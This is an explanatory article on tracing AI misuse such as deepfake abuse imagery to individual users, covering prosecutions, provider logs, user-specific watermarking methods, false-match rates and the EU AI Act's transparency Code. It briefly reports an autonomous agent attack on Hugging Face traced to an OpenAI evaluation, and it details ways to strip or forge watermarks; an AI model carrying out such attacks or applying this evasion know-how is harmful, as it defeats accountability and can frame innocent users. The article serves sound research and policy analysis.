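# Tracing AI misuse to individual users, and what it costs in privacy

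## The steps from a harmful output to a person

Tracing AI misuse means identifying the person who used an AI system to do harm, such as by generating an abusive picture or sending a run of scam messages. Most people use AI through a provider, a company that runs the model on its own computers and gives each customer an account. Providers therefore hold many of the records that could identify the person, and police, courts and victims ask for them. The same records also describe every other customer, almost all of whom did nothing wrong, so any judgement about tracing has to weigh its benefits against their loss of privacy.

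Detection determines whether a piece of content came from a given AI system, while attribution is the separate task of determining which account, and then which person, produced the content or carried out the misuse. *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that first establishes that an image is its own, then infers which of its registered users generated it. This inference identifies an account, and it is a false attribution if that account did not produce the content. Even when the account is correct, the trace can later identify the wrong person.

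### One case, link by link

In May 2026, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two men under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 US law against publishing intimate images, including AI-made ones, without the consent of the person shown. One of them, Arturo Hernandez, allegedly posted about 113 albums depicting some 50 identifiable women to a website. According to *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, the albums held ordinary pictures that morphed into fake nude or sexual ones and drew nearly a million views. The charges are allegations, and Hernandez is presumed innocent.

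Someone who comes across such an album sees the images and an uploader's handle. To trace the maker through the AI system, an investigator must establish four links: from the images to the model that made them, from the model to the account that requested them, from the account to a person, and from that person to evidence a court will accept.

Watermarks are the main tool for tracing content to the model that produced it. A provider can hide a statistical pattern in everything its model produces and later look for that pattern in a file. People commonly weaken or remove the pattern by cropping an image, taking a screenshot of it or turning it into a video. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, treat a missing pattern as inconclusive, because a person can run a model without the marking component and services may not recognise one another's marks. Some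 images come from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. An investigator also may not know which company to ask, since a single image could have come from any of the models a person uses. James Strahler, an Ohio man who pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to publishing AI forgeries, had installed more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio.

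Logs connect the model to an account through the provider's stored records of prompts, outputs, times, network addresses and account details. If the logs still hold the request that produced the image, they show which account sent it. This link is lost if the logs are deleted, and some providers never keep them. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) describes cloud image services as often retaining minimal logs. It proposes embedding an encrypted identifier in the image instead, which a controlled decryption step would link to a user. Unlike a model-level watermark, which is the same for all users, this identifier is different for each account.

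Linking the account to a person is a separate problem, because anyone can open an account under an invented name. A "know your customer" (KYC) requirement, a term from banking, addresses this by making a service verify a customer's real identity before or during service. Without such a check, investigators rely on a payment card, email address, or IP address associated with the account. An IP address identifies an internet connection, and an internet company can match it to a subscriber, which may be a whole household. Even if the identity check was sound, someone else may have used the account because it was stolen or shared. Jia and colleagues warn that neither a service's records nor a user-specific mark identifies a person with certainty.

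Investigators can also use account linking, which means inferring from shared payment, network, device or behaviour data that several accounts belong to one person or group. The FBI seems to have found Hernandez in a similar way. FindLaw reports that he used anonymous email addresses and account names, but the names resembled one another, and an Instagram account in his own name included an email address associated with the uploads. Tech Newsday's *FBI arrests two men in major crackdown on AI deepfake porn* (2026) also lists IP addresses and publicly available information among the clues.

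The last link, from a named person to proof, usually depends on a court order, which lets police search a home or a phone or obtain the contents of an account. A shared device can break this link, since a file on a family computer does not show who was at the keyboard. Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* describes how Strahler uploaded manipulated images of a woman and her mother to an anonymous adult website. The evidence on his devices included more than 3,000 abuse images, some real and some made with AI, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

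A provider's logs can serve as evidence even when investigators don't need them to identify the suspect. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* describes a harassment case in which the FBI already had a suspect who knew the victims personally. The FBI obtained a warrant for his conversations with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and received the prompts used to generate roughly 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled one of the victims.

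The reported clues in Hernandez's case were upload accounts, an email address and a social media profile. They all lead to the person who posted the images, without any evidence from the AI model. That may be enough for this charge, because the Act punishes publication. But the person who posted an image may not have generated it, so evidence linking the image to the model and the account that used it still matters for finding who misused the AI system.

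Errors accumulate along the chain. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four links were right nine times in ten and that their errors were independent. The whole chain would be right about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). In practice, investigators use later findings to test earlier ones, so the real figure could be much higher. But those later findings often come from searching someone's home, a serious intrusion if the trace was wrong.

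### Starting from content, or from inside an account

Unlike Hernandez's case, which began with content anyone could find, many cases begin when a company's software flags activity in a customer's account. CBS News' *Pennsylvania man used X's Grok chatbot to create more than 30 images* describes one. xAI, the company behind Grok, reported 37 image files that a user had uploaded or shared through the chatbot over ten days in April to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. NCMEC passed seven tips to detectives in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The detectives matched the account's email and IP addresses to subscriber records for a 66-year-old man's home and devices, WPXI reports. Police then searched the home under a warrant and, according to the prosecutor, found the flagged account on his phone. He faces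 felony charges and had not been tried at the time of those reports.

xAI needed no watermark for this. The files passed through its own service, attached to an account, so the links from content to model and from model to account held from the start. The uncertainty lay in who used the account, and finding it on the man's phone went some way to settling that.

Reports from companies that make no AI can follow the same route. In October 2025 the messaging platform Discord reported an account that had shared an apparently AI-generated abuse image in a direct message. According to Nashville Banner's *Recent Nashville arrests highlight AI's role in online child sexual exploitation* (2026), NCMEC forwarded the tip with the account's IP address, a detective subpoenaed Google for the subscriber behind that address, and Google's answer led to a house. Police made the arrest nearly eight months after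 receiving the tip. During a delay like that, each company along the way may delete its records before anyone asks for them.

NCMEC received 4,700 reports involving AI in 2023 and more than 400,000 in 2025, according to the Nashville Banner. How quickly police can use a report depends on what the company includes in it. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that reports include account identifiers, the prompt and the file, the times of the activity, and technical details such as device identifiers and IP port numbers. Many customers of an internet company can share one IP address at the same moment, and the port number helps tell them apart. OpenAI also recommends that companies avoid sending more personal data than investigators need, and that a person review each case before the company reports it. The Pennsylvania tips, by contrast, came from what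 WPXI calls automated reports.

Neither direction of tracing is enough when the harm appears in one place and the records are kept in another. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) analyses this split for AI agents, systems in which a model acts through software tools. The victim of a scam call or an attack on a server cannot tell which company's model is behind it. That company can see the model calls and the accounts that made them, but not what the agent then did in the world.

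In 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an autonomous attack on its infrastructure. OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in one of its own evaluations. Chocron and colleagues recount that it was not clear the evaluation had produced the attack until the two investigations connected. Both companies had technical expertise and were investigating, but they had no standard way to find each other.

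The proposed remedy is to plant a distinctive signal, such as an unusual reference code, where the agent will read it, and then ask the provider to search its logs for that signal within a narrow time window. A match identifies the account. The method works for any model that a company hosts, including open-weight models that customers rent from a hosting service. It does not work when the agent's operator runs the model on private machines. Tracing that starts from the provider's side fails in that case too, because no provider is monitoring the model's use.

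Police can also start from the words of a prompt and ask the provider who typed them. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* discusses a warrant to OpenAI in which they did this.

Investigators who start from harmful content act only on harm that has already surfaced, but they can trace it only if providers have already stored records about everyone. A provider that starts from accounts can catch misuse before anything reaches the public, but it has to examine what all its customers type and upload.

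### What a trace is for, and how certain it must be

How reliable a trace has to be depends on how it will be used. Jia and colleagues make the general point that a detector's score may justify a closer look and still be far too weak to support a public accusation. In their example, 1% of images are synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Among 10,000 images, it flags 90 synthetic ones and 99 real ones, so fewer than half of its flags are correct. A human reviewer could check all 189 flagged images, but a flag alone would not prove that an image is synthetic.

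Warning a victim requires the least certainty about who is responsible. A provider or a police officer can tell a woman that someone is circulating fake images of her without knowing who made them. Some remedies also work without identifying the culprit. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey announced the seizure of two web domains that had published hundreds of thousands of forged sexual images and videos. The seizure stopped publication at those addresses, regardless of who had uploaded the material.

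To close an account, a provider has to identify the right account but not the person behind it. The provider decides under its own terms of service, without a judge, and can reverse a mistake if the customer has a way to appeal. PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026) cites July figures from xAI, which says it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC.

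A lawsuit needs a named defendant, and in an American civil case the claimant generally has to show that its account is more likely true than not. xAI's suit against a South Carolina man seeks damages and a permanent ban from Grok. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, calls it one of the first suits by an AI company against a user over explicit content. Police arrested the man in February, months before xAI sued.

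A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but the earlier steps require much less. Police can often get a customer's name, email address and payment details with a subpoena. For the content of conversations, they generally need a search warrant, which a judge can issue only after finding probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a crime. OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* makes the same distinction among the requests the company receives. A trace may therefore be strong enough for a warrant but far too weak for a conviction, and police may search the suspect's home before anyone learns that the trace was wrong.

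### What tracing can cost people who did nothing wrong

Tracing has five drawbacks that need weighing against these uses. Two of them, data collection and self-censorship, can affect every user even if no misuse occurs.

- Collection is a cost even if nobody looks at the records. A provider that wants to be able to trace anyone has to keep information about everyone, and people tell chatbots things about their health, work and relationships that they tell few others.
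- Stored records can leak in a breach. A stolen set of prompts is worse when it comes with verified names, so the identity checks that make a trace more reliable also raise the damage from a theft.
- Governments and companies can put records to later uses that had no part in the reason for keeping them. Pfefferkorn raises the prospect of warrants aimed at prompts about protest, abortion or immigration status.
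- Wrongful accusation can follow from a false attribution, or from a correct attribution to an account that somebody else was using. The person accused may lose an account, or face a search and an arrest, before having any chance to explain.
- Self-censorship happens when people who expect to be traceable stop asking lawful questions. It leaves little evidence behind, because a question that nobody typed appears in no log.

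## Watermarks that carry a user's identifier

A provider that hides an account's identifier in everything the account generates can later trace a picture or text without having kept a copy. This can either protect or reduce privacy. Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, point out that such a mark would let a provider find and close the accounts behind a spam campaign without monitoring every customer's requests. But if someone has a chatbot reword a text to disguise who wrote it, the mark links the reworded text to that person's account. Jiang and colleagues note that the watermarks several large companies already use are the same for every customer, so the evidence on user-specific marks comes from research experiments.

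### Hiding a pattern in the choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "The house was very", for example, "big" might have a probability of 60% and "large" 40%. Either word fits, so the provider can make the choice using numbers that look random but that it can reproduce later.

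A well-known method by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and his colleague Hendrik Kirchner does this in three steps:

1. The software feeds the last few tokens and a secret key into a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but random-looking number.
2. From that number it generates a value u between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary.
3. It picks the token with the largest value of u^(1/p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token.

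Suppose "big" draws 0.5 and "large" draws 0.7. Then "big" scores 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.31 and "large" scores 0.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so the software writes "large". Over many contexts, this rule picks each token with the probability the model gives it, so readers have no reason to notice the rule.

To look for the mark, the provider recomputes u for each token in a suspect text. These values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in text written without the key, but tend to be high in marked text because the rule favours tokens with a high u. The detector adds up −ln(1 − u) over all the tokens. Unmarked text averages 1 per token, so an unmarked 150-token text scores about 150, give or take 12, and a marked text of the same length scores well above that. The calculation needs the key and the text but not the prompt.

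The mark depends on the model having several plausible next tokens. If one token is almost certain, as in a famous quotation, the model picks it whatever values the key produces, so that token adds almost nothing to the evidence.

*WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the knockout tournament that Google's SynthID-Text uses instead. The software draws many candidate tokens from the model. In each round, it uses the secret key to assign every token a 0 or a 1, pairs the candidates, and keeps the one with the higher number from each pair. The last candidate left becomes the next token in the text.

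### Giving each account its own pattern

These methods produce a model-level watermark if every account shares one key. The simplest way to make the watermark user-specific is to feed the account's identifier into the hash function together with the key. For another customer with the same prompt, the function might then produce 0.8 for "big" and 0.3 for "large", and that customer would get "big". To trace a text, the provider computes the text's score under every account's identifier and picks the account with the highest score.

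Computing each user's score separately is slow if there are millions of accounts. In the doctoral thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, Fernandez (2025) speeds this up by generating one long list of random values at each step and shifting it by a different number of places for each user. A single calculation then produces the scores for all users.

A provider can also write the account number in binary and spread its bits over the text. Twenty-seven bits are enough for 100 million accounts, since 2^27 is about 134 million. In the simplest version of Wang and colleagues' design, a hash function assigns each token to one position in the account number. The tournament that picks the token runs normally if the bit at that position is 0, and with all its zeros and ones swapped if the bit is 1. The decoder later groups the tokens by position and recovers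 each bit by checking whether the normal or the swapped scores fit them better.

### Registering and matching images

Many image watermarking methods use two neural networks. An encoder changes the picture slightly so that it carries a string of bits, and a decoder reads the string back. Jiang and colleagues build a tracing system on such a pair. When someone opens an account, the service gives the account its own 64-bit string and stores it. The encoder embeds this string in every picture the user generates.

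When the service later receives a suspect picture, it decodes 64 bits from it and compares them with each stored string by bitwise accuracy, the share of positions that match. If the best match reaches a threshold, the service treats the picture as its own and attributes it to the corresponding account. The experiments set the threshold at 0.9, which requires at least 58 of the 64 bits to match.

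Decoders make mistakes, so two accounts with similar strings are easy to confuse. Each new string should therefore differ as much as possible from all the existing ones. Finding the best such string is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in general. Jiang and colleagues use an algorithm that finds a good string, though not necessarily the best. It starts with a random string, finds the closest existing one, and flips bits on which the two agree. If the new string still matches an existing string in too many bits after eight rounds, the algorithm allows one more matching bit and tries again. This takes about 24 milliseconds per new user.

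Among 100,000 strings picked at random, the closest pair agreed on 87.5% of bits, differing in only 8 places. The algorithm reduced this agreement to 73.4%, a difference of 17 places. With the algorithm's strings, a picture whose decoded string contains six errors still differs from every wrong account's string in at least 11 places, whereas with the random strings it could differ from one in only two.

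The researchers simulated 100,000 users and embedded each user's string in 100 small images generated by Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E 2. With unaltered images, the system identified the right user more than 94% of the time, even for the user with the worst results. The average was 99.8% with one encoder and the Stable Diffusion images, and it rose to 100.0% when the system took a majority vote over several images known to come from the same user.

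Almost none of 1,000 ordinary pictures triggered a match. But that test is too small to reveal an error that happens once in several thousand, and a large service would check far more pictures.

### How often chance names an innocent user

The decoder returns 64 bits even for a photograph that has nothing to do with the service. If those bits are like coin tosses, the chance that 58 or more of them match a particular account's string is about 4.5 × 10^-12, or 1 in 220 billion.

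The service doesn't compare the photograph with one account, however. It searches all of them, and every comparison is another opportunity for a coincidence. Jiang and colleagues bound the resulting false detection rate (FDR), the probability that an unrelated picture matches somebody:

FDR ≤ 1 − Pr(n′ < τn)^s

Here n is the number of bits, τ is the threshold, s is the number of users, and n′ is the number of bits that agree by chance. The probability that one comparison correctly produces no match is Pr(n′ < τn). Raising this to the power s gives the probability that all s comparisons produce no match, and subtracting that from 1 gives the probability of at least one false match. For 100 million users, that probability is about 4.5 × 10^-4, or 1 in 2,200.

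The formula assumes that the service chose the strings independently, which isn't true if it deliberately kept them apart. Adding the 100 million small probabilities gives nearly the same upper limit without that assumption.

The assumption that decoded bits behave like coin tosses matters much more. Jiang and colleagues found that, on ordinary photographs, some bits came out as 1 more often than others. If each bit can agree with a stored string 55% of the time instead of 50%, their bound for 100 million users rises to 6%. The rate they measured in experiments was well below the bound, so 6% is probably too pessimistic. Still, the bias raises the bound more than a hundredfold, and a provider would have to test its own decoder on a very large set of unrelated pictures before anyone could rely on the smaller figure.

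The strength of a match as evidence against an accused person depends heavily on how investigators found the name. If police already had a suspect and asked the provider to compare the picture with that one account, the probability of a coincidental match is 1 in 220 billion, or about 1 in 1.6 billion with the biased bits. If the provider searched all 100 million accounts, the probability of a coincidental match is at least 1 in 2,200. A prosecutor who quoted the single-comparison figure after a search of the whole database would overstate the evidence by a factor of 100 million.

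Even if only 1 in 2,200 unrelated pictures matches someone's account, the probability that an accused user is innocent can be much higher. Suppose a provider checks a million pictures, of which 1,000 came from its service. It would correctly trace nearly all of those 1,000, but it would also match about 450 unrelated pictures to somebody's account, so nearly a third of the names it produced would be wrong. A defendant would therefore need to know how many accounts the provider searched, how many pictures it checked and how closely the strings agreed.

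A stricter threshold would make false matches much rarer while missing few of the service's own pictures, as long as they are unaltered. If the service required 61 matching bits instead of 58, the chance of a false match among 100 million users, by the coin-toss calculation, would fall to about 1 in 4 million. A decoder that reads 99% of bits correctly would then miss only about 0.4% of the service's own pictures. Compression and editing add decoding errors, so the stricter threshold would miss more of the altered pictures.

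In text, repetition can cause false matches. Fernandez examined a detector for a common type of watermark that favours a secretly chosen "green" part of the vocabulary at each step. An unmarked 256-token list of insect species received a p-value of 10^-21, meaning that unmarked text should almost never score so high. This happened because the same few tokens recurred on every line and the detector counted each recurrence as new evidence. When it counted each combination of a token and its preceding context only once, the measured rate of false alarms matched the theoretical rate in nearly all settings.

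Fu and Russell measured how false alarms grow as a provider adds users. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture of marked and unmarked texts, using the best score over all identifiers to decide whether a text was marked. The system wrongly flagged 17.8% of unmarked texts with 20 identifiers and 29.5% with 2,000. These rates are high partly because the researchers tuned the threshold on sample data instead of fixing a very low false-alarm rate in advance.

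Their remedy is to divide the tokens into two groups. One carries a mark common to all users, which is used to detect whether the text came from the model, and the other carries the identifier. With 1,000 identifiers, this cut the false alarm rate from 23.1% to 10.9%, which would still be far too high for accusing anyone. Since fewer tokens carried the identifier, the share of texts that the system classified entirely correctly fell from 75.4% to 71.5%.

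### How much text a trace needs

Fernandez takes a cautious approach by fixing the false-alarm rate first. The experiment, which first appeared in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), simulated 1,000 users who each generated 100 texts averaging 149 tokens, roughly a long paragraph. It then added identifiers with no associated texts to imitate a larger service. With a false-alarm rate of one in a million and 10,000 users, the system traced 46% of the texts to the correct user with Aaronson and Kirchner's method and 55% with the green-list method. At this strict threshold, it never attributed a flagged text to the wrong user, but it failed to trace about half the texts.

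Newer methods recover more information from the same amount of text. In *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) embedded 20 bits in 200 tokens, enough to number about a million accounts. Their method recovered the complete message 97.6% of the time, against 49.2% for an earlier method. The remaining 2.4% could still be a problem, because if a service has assigned nearly all of the million numbers, a misread number will usually point to another customer unless the provider adds a check that rejects doubtful readings.

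Wang and colleagues report the share of individual bits that their method reads correctly, which is higher than the share of complete identifiers it reads correctly. The table gives their results for one model, Llama 3 8B, at two maximum text lengths. The last column is calculated from their figures, assuming that errors in different bits are independent.

| Identifier length | Bits correct, up to 128 tokens | Bits correct, up to 256 tokens | Complete identifier correct, up to 256 tokens |
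|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 98.2% | 99.0% | 85% |
| 24 bits | 94.3% | 97.2% | 51% |
| 32 bits | 91.5% | 95.8% | 25% |
| 48 bits | 86.2% | 91.6% | 1.5% |

Errors probably cluster in a few difficult texts. If so, more identifiers would be recovered intact than the last column indicates. A provider could also use spare bits for error correction, or match the decoded identifier to the nearest registered one, as Jiang and colleagues do for images. Even so, 96% accuracy per bit is very different from naming the right account 96% of the time.

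Decoding accuracy also depends heavily on the model and the task. When a version of Google's Gemma 2 trained to follow instructions summarised documents, the decoder read only 66% of bits correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same task, it read 95.5% correctly for Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral. This is probably because some models are much more certain of their next word, which leaves less choice in which to hide a mark. A provider can't assume that accuracy measured on one model will carry over to another.

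### Prompting again and pooling outputs

These experiments test each text as the model wrote it, but people rarely use a chatbot's first answer unchanged. They ask again, combine parts of several answers and add their own sentences. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, call this adaptive prompting and point out that earlier mathematical guarantees covered only a single answer to a single prompt.

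An artificial example in the paper shows why the gap matters. In it, a system watermarks every answer unless the prompt already contains watermarked text. The system meets the old guarantee because every answer to an ordinary prompt carries the mark. But a user can paste an answer back in, ask the model to repeat it, and get a copy without the mark.

The motivating case for their own design is a romance scam run by a chatbot. A messaging platform that detects AI text can ban the bot, but the scammer moves to another platform. Tracing the messages to the scammer's account would let the model's provider cut off the scammer's access.

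The design can build on any watermark that marks text only as coming from the model, if that watermark meets strict conditions. For each bit position in the user's identifier, the provider creates two secret keys, one for 0 and one for 1. The model's output consists of blocks, each unpredictable enough to hold a detectable mark. For each block, the software picks a position at random and marks the block with the key for the user's bit at that position. To trace a text, the provider tests all the keys to find which one of each pair was used. A 27-bit identifier, enough for 100 million users, needs only 54 keys instead of one per user. A single surviving block is enough to show that the text came from the model, but identifying the user takes many blocks.

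Users can also work together, each generating part of a text from a different account. If the identifiers are ordinary account numbers, the one decoded from the combined text can belong to an innocent person. For example, suppose two colluders have the four-bit identifiers 0101 and 0011. These agree in the first and last positions, but in the two middle positions the mixed text can carry either user's bit. The decoder might therefore read 0001 or 0111, both of which may belong to innocent users. In a service with 100 million accounts and 27-bit numbers, about three quarters of all possible numbers are in use, so a mixed number will usually belong to an innocent user.

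A fingerprinting code prevents this by giving users much longer, specially structured identifiers called codewords. Film distributors can use such codes to identify a reviewer who leaked an advance copy, even if several reviewers splice their copies together. In the code by the mathematician Gábor Tardos, the provider randomly picks a secret bias for each position, then sets each user's bit there by tossing a coin with that bias. An innocent user's codeword matches the spliced copy only by chance. Because every bit in that copy comes from a colluder's codeword, over thousands of positions at least one colluder's codeword matches it noticeably more closely than an innocent user's would.

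Protecting against collusion requires a much longer code. Cohen and colleagues give the length of a Tardos code as 100c² ln(n)λ bits, where c is the number of colluders, n is the number of users and λ is a parameter that sets how rare errors must be. If ε is the probability of accusing anyone innocent, the length is about 100c² ln(n/ε). For two colluders, 100 million users and an ε of one in a million, this comes to 100 × 4 × ln(10^14), or about 12,900 bits, compared with the 27 bits needed if no users collude.

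Longer codewords need more text, because the software picks positions at random and will repeat some before it has covered them all. According to the paper's formula, recovering every bit with a failure probability of one in a million takes about 460 blocks for a 27-bit identifier and about 300,000 blocks for a 12,900-bit codeword. Even if each block were a single word, the longer codeword would need as much text as several novels. Cohen and colleagues show that codes which tolerate missing bits scale better. The one they analyse has a very large constant, but they mention another that seems much shorter in practice. For now, resistance to pooling is mathematically possible only for very large bodies of text, and a scam message is too short to benefit from it.

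Their strongest guarantee also requires that nobody without the key can tell marked text from unmarked text. Aaronson and Kirchner's method and the green-list method don't fully meet this condition. Without it, the proof covers only texts that include nearly everything the colluders generated.

### Removing the mark

Users can try to avoid being traced by damaging the watermark. Ordinary image processing does limited harm to watermarks. Jiang and colleagues trained one of their encoders to withstand compression, noise, blur and changes in brightness, and its attributions stayed accurate until the JPEG quality setting fell below about 40 out of 100, by which point the image was visibly degraded.

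Deliberate attacks are more effective, though how much they damage the picture depends on the attacker's access. An attacker with a copy of the decoder can reduce correct attributions to zero with changes too small to see. An attacker who can only submit pictures to the service's detector and see the results can also remove the mark every time, but in the experiments this badly degraded the image, even after many queries. A provider therefore has good reason to keep its decoder secret and limit queries to its detector, but both measures make it harder for outsiders to check an attribution.

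Editing does more damage to watermarks in text. Fernandez replaced 30% of the tokens at random and tested whether the detector could still find any watermark, which it must do before it can identify a user. With the same settings as in the identification experiment, the share of texts detected fell from 71% to 6% for Aaronson and Kirchner's method and from 76% to 3% for the green-list method.

This happens because the hash function in these settings uses the four preceding tokens, so replacing one token also spoils the calculation for the next four. If 30% of tokens change, a token and its four predecessors are all unchanged only 17% of the time. With a single preceding token, both are unchanged 49% of the time, and the detector still found 20% to 30% of the edited texts. But hashing fewer tokens made the model repeat itself more and lowered the quality of the text.

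Jiang and colleagues applied their method to text and found that automatic paraphrasing, which changes the wording throughout, reduced both detection and attribution almost to zero. Training the decoder on paraphrased examples improved the results.

The newer method by Wang and colleagues is more robust. Under a range of attacks, including word deletion, synonym substitution and paraphrasing, it correctly recovered an average of 91.1% of the bits in a 16-bit identifier from texts of 256 tokens. It also remained very good at distinguishing marked text from unmarked text. But if errors were independent, only about 22% of the identifiers would be recovered in full. A provider may therefore be able to tell that its model wrote an edited text even when it can no longer identify the user who generated it.

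*PersonaMark* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) puts the watermark in the grammatical structure of sentences rather than in individual words. The system generates several candidate sentences, sorts their structures into two equal groups using a hash function that differs for each user, and keeps only sentences from one group. Replacing a word with a synonym usually doesn't change the structure, and detection remained strong after the researchers replaced 40% of the words.

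The weakness of this approach is that each sentence carries very little information about the user. An unrelated user's hash function would accept a given sentence half the time. After 20 sentences, about one unrelated user in a million would still match all of them by chance, or about 95 people in a service with 100 million accounts.

All of these results apply only where the provider runs the model, since people who run a downloaded one can leave out the watermark.

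### Framing another user

Spoofing is a more serious risk for a user-specific watermark than for a model-level one, because a forged mark points to a particular person. The forger needs examples of the victim's marked output, and many people post theirs publicly.

The difficulty of this forgery depends on the watermark. Some methods add nearly the same pattern to every picture. An attacker can average many of the victim's pictures to blur out their contents, isolate the pattern and add it to something else. Jiang and colleagues cite such forgeries succeeding against three image watermarks. They also ran the attack against three methods whose pattern depends on the picture, using 1,000 unmarked images, and it never succeeded.

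That result is encouraging, but it covers one attack on three methods and is weak evidence about stronger attacks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the watermarking system can forge marks easily, and they consider such access unrealistic for outsiders. But a dishonest employee or someone who has stolen the keys would have it, and could attach any customer's identifier to any content.

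An attacker may not need to forge a watermark to implicate a user, because a mark that survives the user's edits also survives anyone else's. Qu and colleagues prove that their mark withstands an average of 17 edits in each 200-token paragraph. This robustness is meant to stop users from removing their own identifiers, but it also lets a stranger take a harmless paragraph that someone generated and posted, insert a threat or reverse its meaning with a few words, and leave the original user's identifier in place. The same applies to an innocent picture that someone else makes abusive by altering one part of it. The trace would correctly identify the account that generated the original, but not the person who made it harmful.

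Digital signatures have the opposite properties. Under C2PA, a standard for recording where media came from, changing a single pixel invalidates the signature. This prevents anyone from passing off an altered picture as the signed original, but it also lets anyone who wants to avoid a trace break the signature easily.

The accused user's best defence would be the original output, which would show what somebody had changed. The provider can supply that output only if it has stored what its customers generate, and a watermark was supposed to make such storage unnecessary.

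## Why deployed watermarks identify the model and not the user

The watermarks that large AI providers added to their products in 2026 show which company's model was probably involved, but not whose account was used. The providers were responding to Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which since August 2, 2026 has required them to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that a machine can recognise the content as artificial. It doesn't require them to record who requested the content.

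The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission says signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must justify their own methods to national authorities. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Information Age names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among those that agreed to the rules. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, providers had until December 2 to bring older models into line.

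### What the marks contain

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, Google's tournament method. Anthropic states that neither the watermark nor its key would let anyone recover information about the user, their organisation or their chats. This rules out encoding an account number in the pattern or giving each account its own key. InfoQ (2026) reports that the watermark works the same way on the web, in developer tools and on partner clouds. Anthropic applies it worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to Europe.

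OpenAI announced its own watermarking method, textGrain, on October 5. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presents it as a phased response to the AI Act. Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) reports that the watermark is on by default for eligible EU users of ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, and that developers building on OpenAI's models can turn it on anywhere in the world.

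OpenAI's assurance, as Rijo reports it, is narrower than Anthropic's. The detector shows only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and doesn't identify the user or reveal prompts or conversations. But a detector could give the same yes-or-no answer even if the company marked each account's output with a different key. The assurance therefore covers what outsiders can learn from the detector, but not what OpenAI could learn.

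It is hard to tell even whether a text is watermarked. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) reports that the detection rate for 400-token texts falls from 92% to 66% when synonyms replace 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replace 25%. An account identifier would have to fit more information into the same words. If each account had its own key instead, a 1% false-positive rate would be too high to identify a user, because checking a text against 100 million keys would produce about a million chance matches.

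Image and audio files can hold more information. For these, the Code generally asks for both an invisible watermark and digitally signed metadata attached to the file. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the Code's criteria for the signed metadata. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes using C2PA and Google's SynthID watermark for images, and SynthID for audio. C2PA metadata can record which tool made the file and when. Anthropic also attaches C2PA metadata, which shows that Claude was involved and contains no identifying information.

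The C2PA format doesn't guarantee anonymity, because it can hold a creator's name, which a photographer might add to claim credit. Whether a file contains its creator's name depends on what the software writes into it.

### Who may use the detectors

Anyone can check a file for these companies' marks. OpenAI has a public web tool for images and audio, and says the tool does not identify who created the content. Anthropic offers a free checker for its C2PA notes.

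Access to the text detectors is much more limited. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for organisations such as regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups, and for businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case. It says it keeps the tool off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. The Code allows such restrictions until more reliable methods become standard, but requires signatories to give access, under safeguards, to verified experts with a legitimate need.

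Police are among those experts, and the Code entitles them to use detectors for free, with no limit on volume. A positive result can show them which company to ask for records, but it can't identify a suspect.

The Code also protects the people who run the checks. A journalist might upload a leaked document to find out whether it is genuine, and a stored copy could expose the source. Signatories must delete submitted content immediately after the check and may keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to prevent abuse.

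### What the European Code allows providers to record

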